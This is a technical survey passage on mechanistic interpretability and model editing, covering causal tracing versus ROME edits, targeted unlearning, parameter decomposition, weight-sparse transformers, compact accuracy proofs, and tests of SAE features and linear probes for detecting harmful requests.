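An average over many facts can hide mismatches between where each fact is located and where it is edited. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, traced 652 facts individually in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. ROME and its successor MEMIT, which spreads an edit over several layers, change GPT-J somewhere in layers 4 to 9, but causal tracing placed many of the facts elsewhere, for example in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. If location matters, an edit at layer 6 should work best on the facts that tracing finds there.

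For each fact, Hase and colleagues measured how much of the lost probability came back when they restored the MLP outputs of five neighbouring layers. They then used ROME to write in a false answer at each of nine layers in turn, and scored every edit by

(P after − P before) / (1 − P before),

where P is the probability of the new answer. An edit that raises P from 0.02 to 0.99 scores 0.97/0.98, or about 0.99.

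At layer 6 the correlation between the tracing effect and this score was −0.13, and at most layers it was close to zero. Hase and colleagues also found that the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in the scores, the tracing effect explained 1.6%, and the two together explained 94.8%. Someone who already knows which layer ROME will edit therefore learns almost nothing more about the score from tracing the fact.

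These percentages slightly exaggerate the contrast. ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer except the last, so most of the variance probably comes from the last layer's failures, and tracing had little left to explain. But the finding also held when Hase and colleagues scored paraphrases or similar subjects instead, and when they used GPT-2 XL, a second dataset or another way of locating facts.

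Perhaps writing in a false answer was the wrong kind of edit to compare with tracing. Hase and colleagues therefore tried four others, here for a prompt that asks where the Autonomous University of Madrid is:

- tracing reversal, which makes the model give the answer it gives when noise hides the subject;
- fact erasure, which lowers the probability of "Spain";
- fact amplification, which raises it;
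- fact forcing, which makes the model answer "Spain" even when noise hides the subject.

"Does Localization Inform Editing?" tested each kind of edit with ROME, MEMIT and fine-tuning of one layer or five. Tracing effects never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variance in edit success. The clearest link was for fact forcing by fine-tuning. Fact forcing copies the set-up of causal tracing and has little practical use. Even there, always editing the same early-to-middle layer worked better than editing the layer that tracing picked out.

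### How an edit can work in the wrong place

Both results can be right because every layer adds to the same running total. Suppose layers 16 to 20 together raise the logit of "Seattle" by 4. If an edit at layer 6 raises the logit of "Paris" by 10, the answer changes even though layers 16 to 20 still do what they did before. ROME is well suited to such edits because it searches for v\* by running the whole model, which accounts for whatever the later layers add. Hase and colleagues sum up their hypothesis as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They did not test it, and they found it surprising because swapping a transformer's layers badly damages the model.

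Causal tracing also measures activations, not weights. An activation at layer 15 contains everything that earlier layers have added, so a large effect may only mean that the information had arrived by that layer. Tracing did correctly indicate that the last token of the subject is the best position for ROME edits.

A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that a researcher has found where a fact is stored, unless edits elsewhere have failed. Hase and colleagues list many studies in which researchers tested only the location they had proposed.

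### Editing the lookup instead of the output

An override may be enough to update a fact, but removing private or dangerous information requires erasing the old knowledge. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) argue that causal tracing tends to pick out components that turn knowledge into an answer, because it scores them by their effect on the output. They looked instead for the MLPs that first add a fact to the subject's representation.

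For a set of 1,567 athletes, they trained probes to read each athlete's sport from the activations and chose the layers where the probes' accuracy rose steeply, roughly layers 2 to 8. CounterFact has too many possible answers for probing, so they used path patching to find the components that write the answer directly, and then the MLPs that feed those components. They fine-tuned only the chosen parts of Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B.

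One task was to make the model unlearn which athletes play basketball. The table shows accuracy after unlearning, including on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam used to check for general damage. "Attribution patching" is a fast approximation of patching.

| Weights trained | Basketball, original prompt | Basketball, multiple choice | Other athletes | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-lookup MLPs | 0.2% | 11.0% | 99.5% | 61.3% |
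| All weights | 0.0% | 19.6% | 98.5% | 59.5% |
| All MLPs | 0.0% | 27.9% | 99.4% | 60.6% |
| Chosen by attribution patching | 0.0% | 76.7% | 100.0% | 60.2% |
| Chosen by causal tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% | 99.8% | 61.1% |

After training on the parts chosen by attribution patching, the model never gave the right sport in the original format, but it still picked it from a list three times in four. Editing the lookup MLPs instead cut this to 11%, though training all the weights came fairly close. The 11% may overstate how well the edit removed the fact. Random guessing among four options would pick basketball about a quarter of the time, so the model may partly have learned to avoid that answer.

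A second task, which assigned wrong sports to 16 or 64 athletes from all three sports in the data, rules this out. On multiple-choice questions, the lookup edits beat the others by more than 40% at making the model choose the new sport. Guo and colleagues then retrained the edited models on the true sports of half these athletes and tested them on the other half. Up to 63% of the forgotten information came back after edits to parts found by causal tracing, compared with about 20% after edits to the lookup MLPs. In the early layers of models edited by the output-based methods, probes could still read the original sport with almost 100% accuracy at their peak, as one would expect if the edit had only overridden it.

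The advantage over using no localisation is less certain. In the retraining test, training all the weights, or even a random selection of them, was competitive with the lookup edits. On CounterFact, no method let more than 7% of the facts return, so the test couldn't show which was better. Guo and colleagues agree with Hase and colleagues about causal tracing, which did no better than updating the entire model. But they disagree that locating a mechanism is useless for editing, and their multiple-choice results are good evidence that it can help. Finding the mechanism, however, required a theory of factual recall and a good deal of manual analysis.

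### Results on newer models

Later work mostly confirms that causal tracing is a poor guide to where to edit individual facts. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), causal tracing placed the fact about the Eiffel Tower's location at layer 12, 16 or 20, depending on the prompt's wording. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (Datta, Liu and Chhabra, 2026) compared editing each fact at its own best layer with editing all facts at the best single layer, with both choices made in hindsight. On a dataset of simple questions, Gemma3-12B's accuracy on the new answers was 0.976 with the single layer and almost 1.000 with the individual layers. On a dataset made from biographies, the scores were 0.854 and 0.930, while the layer chosen by causal tracing scored 0.682.

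Since one layer suits nearly every fact, tracing each fact separately is of little use. But the best layer differs between models, and tracing might still help to find it. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied two models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. Across layers, the correlation between tracing effects and edit success was 0.98 in LLaDA but 0.33 in Dream, because edits in Dream worked well over a much wider range of layers than tracing identified. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) reports that layers with larger tracing effects also gave better edits.

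Researchers still use tracing this way. *Moir* (2026) uses it to choose six neighbouring layers to edit in each model, and finds the peak for Llama-3.1-8B at layer 4. Datta and colleagues propose a method that needs less computation, which picks the layer where the gradients for the old and new answers have the largest dot product. Edits at the layers it picked were usually better than edits at those picked by tracing, although on GPT-2 XL the average gain in the overall score was only about 2%.

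None of this settles whether knowing a fact's true location would help, because nobody knows it in an ordinary model. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) fixed the location in advance. They trained OLMo models of 1 and 7 billion parameters on the personal details of invented people, divided into groups. Training on each group could change only that group's own random 5% of a pool containing most of the model's weights. They then tested how precisely several unlearning methods removed some of the details. They scored precision as the probability that a method had altered a weight holding those details more than a weight that didn't hold them, so guessing would score 0.5. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best existing method scored 0.515. AlphaEdit, a descendant of ROME, was no more precise.

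A simple method that was given the right weights erased the addresses about as well as the best existing method and did less damage to the model's other abilities. Fewer addresses also came back after further training. For phone and licence numbers, however, the best existing method resisted retraining equally well. Scattering knowledge over random weights is also artificial, and Boglioni and colleagues concede that ordinary models may not store memories in any small set of weights. The experiment therefore supports locating knowledge before erasing it, but only when the knowledge has a definite location.

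### Side effects and repeated edits

After ROME edits, the share of similar subjects for which the model gave the right answer fell only slightly, from 78.1% to 75.4% on GPT-2 XL and from 83.0% to 78.9% on GPT-J. This test misses smaller changes because it counts a subject as unharmed whenever the old answer remains more probable than the new one. Human readers also found text from ROME-edited models somewhat less fluent than text from models with limited fine-tuning. The edits also work in only one direction, so a model edited to place the Space Needle in Paris may still name it as Seattle's iconic landmark, and correcting that takes a second edit.

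A better choice of layer doesn't necessarily reduce side effects. Datta and colleagues used R-ROME, a revised version of ROME, on Gemma3-12B, and compared their chosen layer with the average of three random ones. Accuracy on the edited question rose from 0.82 to 0.95, but the score for keeping unrelated answers unchanged fell from 0.80 to 0.77. The score for questions that depend on the new fact was only 0.52, so the model often failed to apply it.

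Repeated editing adds these errors together. After a first edit, the matrix returns exactly v₁ for the key k₁. Each later edit *i* adds Λᵢ(C⁻¹kᵢ)ᵀk₁ to that output. A hundred such terms that point in similar directions may do harm even if each is harmless alone. Meng and colleagues designed ROME for one fact at a time, and its original form became unstable over a sequence of edits. R-ROME addresses this by using the averaged key throughout the formula. But editing in batches isn't always harmful. When Guo and colleagues used fine-tuning to edit 64 facts in four groups of 16, the edits held up marginally better in multiple-choice questions than when all 64 were edited at once.

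AlphaEdit is designed to prevent side effects by restricting each update to directions that the facts it should preserve don't use. In experiments by Boglioni and colleagues, it still couldn't separate similar details, and stronger settings removed the details it should have kept almost as fast as the ones it was meant to remove. This limit may depend partly on the model. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) compared the same three unlearning methods on the same data and varied only the model. Models that stored different pieces of knowledge more separately lost less of what they were meant to keep.

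## Do weight decompositions and sparse models allow better edits?

ROME writes a new fact into a matrix without first establishing what the matrix already does. Features and attribution graphs don't show this, because they describe a model's activations and not the weights that produce them. For example, a transcoder feature might mark the start of an emoticon such as ":)". The feature's directions belong to the transcoder, which has a different structure from the model, so a developer can't tell from them which of the model's weights to change. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, which the interpretability company Goodfire published in May 2026, criticises activation-based descriptions for this reason and adds that they are a poor basis for predicting the model's behaviour on a different distribution of inputs.

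To work with weights directly, researchers have either split a finished model's weights into meaningful pieces or trained a model with few enough weights for people to follow.

### Splitting up the weights

There are infinitely many ways to write a matrix as a sum of pieces, and most are meaningless. Parameter decomposition narrows the choice by requiring the model to need only a few pieces on any input and each piece to be as simple as possible.

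In *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues introduced an attribution-based version of weight decomposition. Each component had a value for every weight in the network. For every input, they used gradients to estimate how much each component mattered, ran the network with only the highest-ranked ones, and trained the components to reproduce the original output. They also penalised the rank of the matrices in the active components to keep them simple. But each component takes up as much memory as the model, and *AI Engram* (2026) describes the method as highly sensitive to its settings.

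*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) made the method take less compute. It uses rank-one pieces, each with one read direction v and one write direction u. It also replaces the gradient estimates with a trained network that predicts which pieces the model can do without on each token. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey checked these predictions by ablating random combinations of pieces, mostly in toy models. Goodfire's version keeps this design and adds an adversary.

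The predicted importance of piece *c* on a token is a number g꜀ between 0 and 1. If it is 1, the piece has to stay. If it is 0, removing all or part of the piece should leave the output unchanged. To test this, the method runs the model with the altered weights

W′ = m₁u₁v₁ᵀ + m₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + m_Δ Δ,

where each mask m꜀ can take any value from g꜀ to 1, and the mask on the remainder Δ any value from 0 to 1. Leaving aside some scaling, training minimises

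β₁ D(worst masks) + β₂ D(random masks) + β₃ Σ g꜀ᵖ + β₄ Σ g꜀ᵖ log₂(1 + n꜀) + β₅ ‖Δ‖².

D is the KL divergence between the original and altered models' output probabilities, which is zero when the probabilities are identical. The sums run over tokens and pieces, *p* is a positive constant, and n꜀ is roughly the number of tokens in the batch on which piece *c* matters. The β's set the weight of each term.

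The adversary matters when pieces cancel each other out. Suppose one piece raises a logit by 3 and another lowers it by 3. Removing both leaves the logit unchanged, so a test that removes all the supposedly unimportant pieces at once would count both as unimportant. Random masks change the logit by 1 on average, while the adversary searches for the most damaging masks and finds that removing only one piece changes it by 3. This larger change pushes training more strongly towards counting both pieces as important.

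The fourth term penalises pieces that do several unrelated jobs. For one piece that matters on 8 tokens, the term is 8 × log₂ 9, or about 25.4. For two pieces that matter on 4 tokens each, it totals 8 × log₂ 5, or about 18.6. The third term is the same in both cases. The Goodfire team had noticed that some pieces seemed to do one job when their reading was strongly positive and another when it was strongly negative.

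### A small language model in pieces

The team decomposed a four-layer, 67-million-parameter language model they had trained themselves. They allowed up to 38,912 pieces for its 24 weight matrices (not counting those that convert tokens to vectors and back), and the final decomposition used 9,972 of them. On average, 205 pieces mattered at each token.

The table shows how well the model predicts text with different sets of pieces, always without Δ. The last column gives the share of training compute the original model had used when it predicted text equally well.

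| Pieces in use | Loss | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

All the pieces together nearly reproduce the model, but using only those selected for each token loses a good deal of its performance. At equal sparsity, the pieces gave a lower loss than transcoders trained in the usual way. The clear lead disappeared when the team trained and tested the methods on a range of matching objectives.

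The masks are less safe than they look in the table. The KL divergence rose from 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for harmful masks to 40.2 after 320 steps. Setting all the model's weight matrices to zero gives about 67, so removing some combinations of "unimportant" pieces wrecks the model. The team expects to improve on this, but argues that complete robustness would be the wrong goal, because an adversary can also exploit random interference in circuitry that the model isn't using. They suggest aiming for robustness to the ablations that people are likely to make in practice.

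One of their examples shows how misleading a small circuit can be. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. The team searched for the fewest pieces that could produce this answer with all the others removed, and found six, which raised the probability to 0.895. Four carry the femaleness of "princess" to the next token, and two respond to "lost" and favour a pronoun. But when an adversary chose how much of the other pieces to leave in, the probability fell below 0.0005. The six pieces are enough to produce "her", but they don't suppress the other answers that the rest of the model would give. A circuit that the team had pruned against an adversary needed 150 pieces, and the probability could still fall to 0.443.

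A single piece can still have a large and sensible effect. Ablating one of the six, in the last layer's attention output, made "his" the full model's top answer.

### Editing the emoticons

The Goodfire team then tried to make the model complete every emoticon as a surprised face, ":o". The edit couldn't change what follows every colon, because most colons don't begin emoticons. The team found six pieces in one MLP matrix that respond to the first character of an emoticon. They chose one, kept its read direction v, and replaced its write direction u with u′, which promotes the token "o".

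Replacing u with u′ changes the matrix by (u′ − u)vᵀ, which has rank one like a ROME edit. As with ROME, the edit also affects other activations, here in proportion to their dot product with v. The side effects therefore depend on how selective v is, and the team chose pieces for which this dot product was low or zero outside emoticons.

The decomposition doesn't guarantee this selectivity. Its training tests the effect of shrinking or removing pieces, but not of making a piece write something different and much stronger. A piece can also have a large reading on a token where it doesn't matter. For example, one attention piece has a large reading on most verbs like "is" and "seems", but usually matters only after words such as "it" or "there". If an editor strengthened a piece's output, readings that had no effect before might start to have one.

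For comparison, the team trained LoRA adapters on the same matrix to predict "o" after the start of an emoticon and leave the surrounding tokens alone. They measured side effects as the KL divergence from the original model, both on the 20 tokens either side of an emoticon and across the whole dataset. With 947 training examples, LoRA had smaller side effects than the hand edit on both measures. With ten, it had smaller side effects on the nearby tokens, which resembled its training data, but larger ones across the dataset.

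The measure of success also favoured the hand edit because it counted only tokens on which the edited piece was active, so an emoticon that the piece missed would not have lowered the score. The team say that they cherry-picked the example and used the first editing technique they tried. They see promise for such edits where labelled data are hard to obtain, but emoticons are a poor test of this because a simple text search would find plenty of them. The team had also used the piece to select the LoRA examples. A developer might therefore get more from a good piece by using it to collect training examples than by editing it.

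The method's developers produced all these results, using one model and a behaviour they picked because it looked easy to edit. They have released their code, so other researchers can test the method on other behaviours.

### Models with few weights

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI instead trained models to be sparse. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the number they kept, until only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero in their sparsest models. This leaves each neuron with only a few input and output connections. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao says the main advantage is being certain that the model has no interference weights, which are connections that superposition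 produces between unrelated features.

The models learned to predict Python code. The researchers tested them on 20 tasks, each with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quote. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that kept the loss at 0.15 with every other node fixed at its average value. A node is a small unit, such as a single neuron or one channel of an attention head. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary dense models with the same overall loss on code.

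The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quote, and another is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the quote and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where it determines which type of quote the model predicts. People rarely describe part of a language model this completely. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that researchers can also explain a substantial fraction of the remaining weights one at a time, far more than in dense models.

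The model still did each task when only that task's circuit was running, and did it badly when only the circuit was removed. The name movers in GPT-2 small failed a similar removal test because their backups took over, so this result is encouraging for anyone who wants to switch a behaviour off. But removing a circuit might also change other behaviours. The main parts of the string circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses only 9 of them. Some nodes also respond to other things in ordinary code.

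Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. For a given total size, a sparser model has smaller circuits but predicts code less well. Larger models improve on both counts, but the researchers had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect such models ever to match the most capable ones.

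### Are the small circuits the real ones?

Jacob Drori repeated the work outside OpenAI and published the results in February 2026 as *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*. He trained models on simple stories and tested them on three language tasks. The sparse models had smaller circuits on two of the tasks, but on the third only some did, and by a smaller margin.

He then pruned a model for a nonsense task, in which the next word should be "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with more than 95% accuracy. The circuit for the real task of choosing "he" or "she" had about 10 nodes. Nothing in training should have taught the model the nonsense rule, so pruning must have assembled the circuit from parts that serve other purposes.

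Another task used prompts such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be "him". The two names in the pruning data always had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed by producing the pronoun opposite in gender to the second name. The full model can't have relied on this shortcut, because it was right 81% of the time when both names had the same gender. Drori ran the pruning 100 times, and 77 of the circuits reached the target loss, but many of those failed on nearly all same-gender prompts. A developer who based an edit on one of the failing circuits would be relying on a mechanism that doesn't explain the model's behaviour.

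Drori blames the pruning, not the sparse training. He set removed nodes to zero because this gave smaller circuits, but he concedes that using average values, as Gao and colleagues did, might have given more faithful ones. In a comment on the post, a researcher who works on parameter decomposition reported similar problems and suggested that a search that can remove many nodes completely can choose them so that their effects cancel to give the right answer. The six-piece circuit for "her" came from a search of this kind. The commenter's remedy was also to ablate random or adversarial subsets.

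### From a sparse model to a dense one

Nobody is likely to deploy a sparse model, so Gao and colleagues tried to link one to an existing dense model. They trained the sparse model together with "bridges", which translate activations between the two models before every attention and MLP step. They also trained the sparse model and bridges to preserve the dense model's predictions when the computation switches from one model to the other partway through.

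The researchers then chose a channel in the sparse model that represents the type of quote, moved it from its double-quote value towards its single-quote value, and translated the change into the dense model's activations. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single quote rose steeply. In a second experiment, changing a channel for whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect.

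The translation into the dense model is linear, so a given change to one channel always adds the same vector to the dense model's activations, which is steering. Gao and colleagues point out that each bridge can be viewed as a sparse autoencoder (SAE). The bridge may supply better directions than an ordinary SAE, but these two experiments, which the researchers call preliminary, can't show whether it does. The researchers measured whether one token became more likely on two narrow tasks, which is only the first of the five checks for manipulation.

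Neither method has yet produced an edit that beats ordinary fine-tuning with enough data. Sparse training has produced models that can be explained much more clearly, but they are too expensive to use. Weight decomposition has come closer to useful editing, because the emoticon edit worked in an ordinary model and did less damage across the dataset than fine-tuning on ten examples. The Goodfire team propose combining decomposition with fine-tuning by restricting the changes to the read or write directions of chosen pieces. Fine-tuning would then determine the new output, and the decomposition would limit which activations the change could affect.

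## Can knowledge of the parts predict behaviour on untested inputs?

Many of the circuits that Jacob Drori pruned from his sparse models failed on a kind of prompt he had not used to find them. Researchers therefore need to test an explanation of a model on inputs they did not use to develop the explanation. They also need to make their predictions before running those inputs, because people can adjust almost any explanation afterwards to fit the results.

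*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of a translation model that may use a person's profession as a stand-in for gender or may use gender directly. Researchers can reproduce the evidence for both explanations. To find out which one to act on, they have to test the model on inputs for which the two predict different translations, perhaps a sentence about a male nurse.

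A useful prediction must also be better than one based on the model's behaviour alone. If a model gets 99% of test questions right, anyone can predict that it will do well on similar questions. Knowledge of its parts should let us predict more, such as which unfamiliar inputs will make it fail.

### Proving a minimum accuracy

A proof can cover every input at once. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proves minimum accuracies for very small transformers. Each model reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and has to output the largest. It has one attention head, no MLP and, going by the dimensions in the paper, about 8,300 weights. The 151 models, trained from different random starts, averaged 99.92% accuracy over all possible inputs.

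The head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to into the logits. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4. On the input 40, 40, 41, 40, the 41 gets 3.4 times as much attention as each 40, or 53% of the total, so the model should narrowly get the answer right if it copies both numbers equally strongly.

To turn this into a proof, the researchers write a program that calculates a number *b* from the weights, then show mathematically that *b* never exceeds the model's true accuracy. The proof's length is roughly the amount of arithmetic the program does. Running the model on all 64⁴ inputs, almost 17 million, gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of the model. A program that always returns zero also gives a correct lower bound, but that bound provides no information about the model's accuracy.

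Understanding the head makes proofs between these extremes possible. Attention takes a weighted average, so an input with four different numbers behaves roughly like a blend of simpler inputs. If the model is right on 5, 5, 41, 12, on 20, 20, 41, 12 and on the other simple inputs of this kind, it must also be right on 5, 20, 41, 12. The program then only has to check inputs with at most three different numbers. Treating parts of the model separately and assuming the worst about each makes the proofs even shorter. Gross and colleagues compare this to an ablation that sets everything unexplained to its most harmful value.

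| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Check only the simpler inputs | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Treat parts separately, with a correction | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Treat parts separately, without it | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

Checking only the simpler inputs takes about four million times less arithmetic and loses less than five percentage points. Treating the parts separately loses much more, because their worst cases may be unable to happen together. Suppose two parts both depend on a number *y*. If *y* is 1, they contribute 0 and 10, and if *y* is 2, they contribute 10 and 0. The total is always 10, but adding the minimums gives 0. The correction moves the portion that depends on *y* from one part to the other before taking the minimums, which gives 10 here. The researchers knew where to apply it because their interpretation had shown which parts hardly vary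 with which inputs.

The guarantee also gives a way to grade an explanation. Some of the proofs treat attention as depending only on the size of the number. Among proofs of the same type, the guarantee was tighter for models that fit this description more closely.

The main obstacle is unexplained error. Suppose a model adds up 100 errors of size 0.01. If their signs are random, the total is usually around 0.1, but a proof that can't assume random signs must allow for a total of 1. If 100 such totals are then added together, the usual error is about 1 and the worst case is 100. Gross and colleagues ran into this problem with a single attention head. When they simplified each of its matrices separately, the worst combination of errors was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why errors don't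 build up across layers, which would make proofs about deep networks very hard.

Testing is an easier way to estimate accuracy. One of these models would typically make about eight mistakes on 10,000 random inputs, which would show that its accuracy is well above 99%. The proof adds certainty about all 17 million inputs. Gross and colleagues concede that they gained no new qualitative insights into the models from it.

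They repeated the work on 604 models with different numbers of inputs, but these also had only one layer and no MLPs. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes compact proofs as a way to evaluate any mechanistic explanation, however researchers arrived at it. To do this for a language model, someone would first have to formally define good performance over a specified set of inputs, then control the errors through dozens of layers.

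### Guessing the rule from attention

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, looked for a visible sign of how a model would treat unfamiliar inputs, which is weaker than a proof. They trained 270 transformers of one to three layers to judge whether strings of brackets were valid. Two rules fit the training data, because every training string satisfied both or neither. The counting rule requires equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and the nesting rule also requires each closing bracket to match an earlier opening bracket.

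All the models reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings, so their behaviour there revealed almost nothing about which rule they had learned. Li and colleagues then tested the models on strings such as "())(", which are valid under the counting rule but not the nesting rule. Some models accepted these strings and others rejected them. Eighteen of the one-layer models instead judged the new strings by whether the first bracket was an opening one. They can't have been doing this on familiar strings, because they would have misjudged half the invalid ones.

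The researchers looked for signs of the nesting rule in each head's attention from a marker at the end of the string. In "())(", the third position is a violation because closing brackets outnumber opening ones at that point. A head tracks violations on a string if some threshold separates its attention to violations from its attention to other positions. For this string, attention values of 0.1, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.2 would qualify, as would values that were lowest at the violation. The researchers counted a head if it tracked violations on at least 80% of the familiar strings that contained both kinds of position.

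Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head followed the nesting rule on most of the new strings. About a third of the models that followed the rule had no such head. Li and colleagues also compared this sign with other sources of information by measuring how often each ranked a random model that followed the rule above a random one that didn't. Guessing would score 0.5 on this measure.

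| Information used | Settings seen before | New settings |
|---|---|---|
| Heads that track violations | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

The training settings were the number of layers, the number of heads and the strength of weight decay, a penalty on large weights. These settings predicted the rule better than anything inside the model when other models with the same number of layers and weight decay were available for comparison. When no such models were available, the settings did not help, but examining the heads still gave some information. The internal evidence also predicted the rule better than the model's behaviour did.

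Li and colleagues found a similar sign in 79 language models of about 19 million parameters that turned statements into questions. To turn "My dog who doesn't sing does dance" into a question, a model could move the first auxiliary verb, "doesn't", or the main one, "does", which is correct. Of the models with an early head that attended to the main auxiliary on familiar sentences, 76% usually moved the correct verb on new ones. But the reported figures imply that about two thirds of all 79 models also did so, which means that knowing a model had this head improved predictions only modestly.

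Altering a component that predicts a model's behaviour on new inputs does not necessarily change that behaviour in the expected way. When Li and colleagues made all the attention in the bracket models uniform, accuracy on familiar strings fell by only 0.6 percentage points on average, but accuracy on new strings, as judged by the nesting rule, changed substantially. It fell in models with one type of violation-tracking head and rose in models with the other type, which attended to different positions depending on whether the string ended in a violation, even though both types were associated with the nesting rule. In the question models, ablating the predictive heads had almost no effect.

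The reversal depended on how the researchers classified the heads. It appeared when they used behaviour on the new strings, where a quarter of the heads that were of the second type on familiar strings switched to consistently favouring violations. When they used behaviour on familiar strings, as they had for the predictions, ablation tended to make the models follow the nesting rule less, as one would expect if the heads helped the models follow it. The results from the question models are therefore the simpler evidence that a part can predict a behaviour without causing it.

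Li and colleagues had hundreds of models to compare and knew the candidate rules in advance. A developer with one large model has neither advantage. If she already knew which inputs the rules disagree on, she could test the model on those inputs without taking it apart.

### One neuron, three meanings

For larger models, researchers more often start from a description of what a neuron or feature responds to. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) showed how badly such a description can fail on new text. The researchers took a neuron in the last layer of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, and read the sentences that activated it most. In a collection of questions from the website Quora, the top sentences for neuron 221 asked about the meaning of songs. In passages from Wikipedia, they began with dates and described events. In novels,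 they were about people taking out objects such as a business card or a walkie-talkie.

Any one of these collections would have suggested a clear but wrong label. Bolukbasi and colleagues found an average of 2.5 different patterns per neuron across four collections. When two annotators looked at sets of the ten sentences that most activated a neuron, they agreed that 80% of the sets had a pattern, compared with 14% of sets of random sentences. They also agreed on a pattern in 82% of the sets for random directions in the activation space, so a convincing pattern is no evidence that a neuron is special.

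The four collections occupy different regions of BERT's activation space, and nearby sentences within a region tend to be similar. The sentences furthest along any direction are therefore likely to have something in common, but what they share depends on the collection. Similarly, Italy's northernmost towns are in the Alps and Australia's are in the tropics, so nobody could work out what "north" means from either set of towns.

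Some directions did have a more general meaning. For 27% of the neuron-word pairs the team examined in the novels, the word became steadily more or less common as the neuron's activation rose. Only 7.4% showed such a trend in both the novels and one of the Wikipedia collections. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing every interpretation on several datasets. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that the illusion may not affect neurons that promote a particular next token when they are studied on a mixed body of text, though the problem could return if a neuron's strongest activations all came from one kind of text.

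### Features that fail to activate

A description of the text that activates a feature can be correct and still not show which similar text fails to activate it. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured how often SAE features fail to activate on similar text. For each feature, they gave a language model 15 passages that activated it and asked for ten new ones like them. The feature's sensitivity is the share of new passages that activate it. They used passages instead of a written label because an inaccurate label could also have lowered the score.

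On Gemma-2-2B, average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 for dictionaries of about 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 for dictionaries of about a million. One known reason features miss relevant text is that the sparsity penalty favours using a specific feature alone over pairing it with a general one. A feature for mathematics may therefore stay off when a feature for algebra is on.

Tian and colleagues found poor sensitivity in a small share of interpretable features, although they write that many have it. Of 1,347 features with very high interpretability scores, 82 activated on no more than half of the new passages, and 23 on no more than a fifth. The problem seems to lie in the features rather than the passages, because people judged 79% of the passages that failed to activate a feature to be indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of those that did activate it. The test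 left out rare features and those that needed more context than a short passage provides. This removed 79% of the features in the largest dictionaries, so nobody knows how sensitive most features in those dictionaries are.

For the remaining features, the usual examples predict activation on similar text fairly well. A developer who monitors a feature to detect harmful requests could still miss some, because a harmful request may not activate the feature.

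### Probes on unfamiliar prompts

Features also need to be compared with simpler detectors. In *Negative results for SAEs on downstream tasks* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained classifiers to recognise harmful requests from the activations of the instruction-following version of Gemma 2 9B. They compared an ordinary linear probe, which could use the whole activation, with sparse SAE probes, which could use only one or a few features. They expected the SAE probes to do better on unfamiliar prompts because probes with fewer features would be less likely to learn accidental patterns in the training data.

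The unfamiliar prompts came from different datasets and included jailbreaks absent from training. Some harmless prompts contained alarming text but asked only for something like synonyms of its key words. A probe that reacted only to alarming words would fail on these prompts.

The linear probe scored about 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts, which is almost perfect on the scale that Li and colleagues used. No single SAE feature could fit even the training examples. A probe on about 20 features could, but it did noticeably worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar prompts. The team had expected the opposite. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap. A linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction scored 0.002 lower than the original linear probe on familiar prompts and 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones, so some of the information that the SAE dropped mattered mostly outside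 the training distribution.

The SAEs did help clean the data. One of the features that best separated the training prompts responded to question marks, which showed that only the harmless prompts contained questions. Removing such accidental patterns probably helped the linear probe as well. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that simple methods can find these patterns too, and that adding SAE probes to a set of ordinary ones does not consistently improve results.

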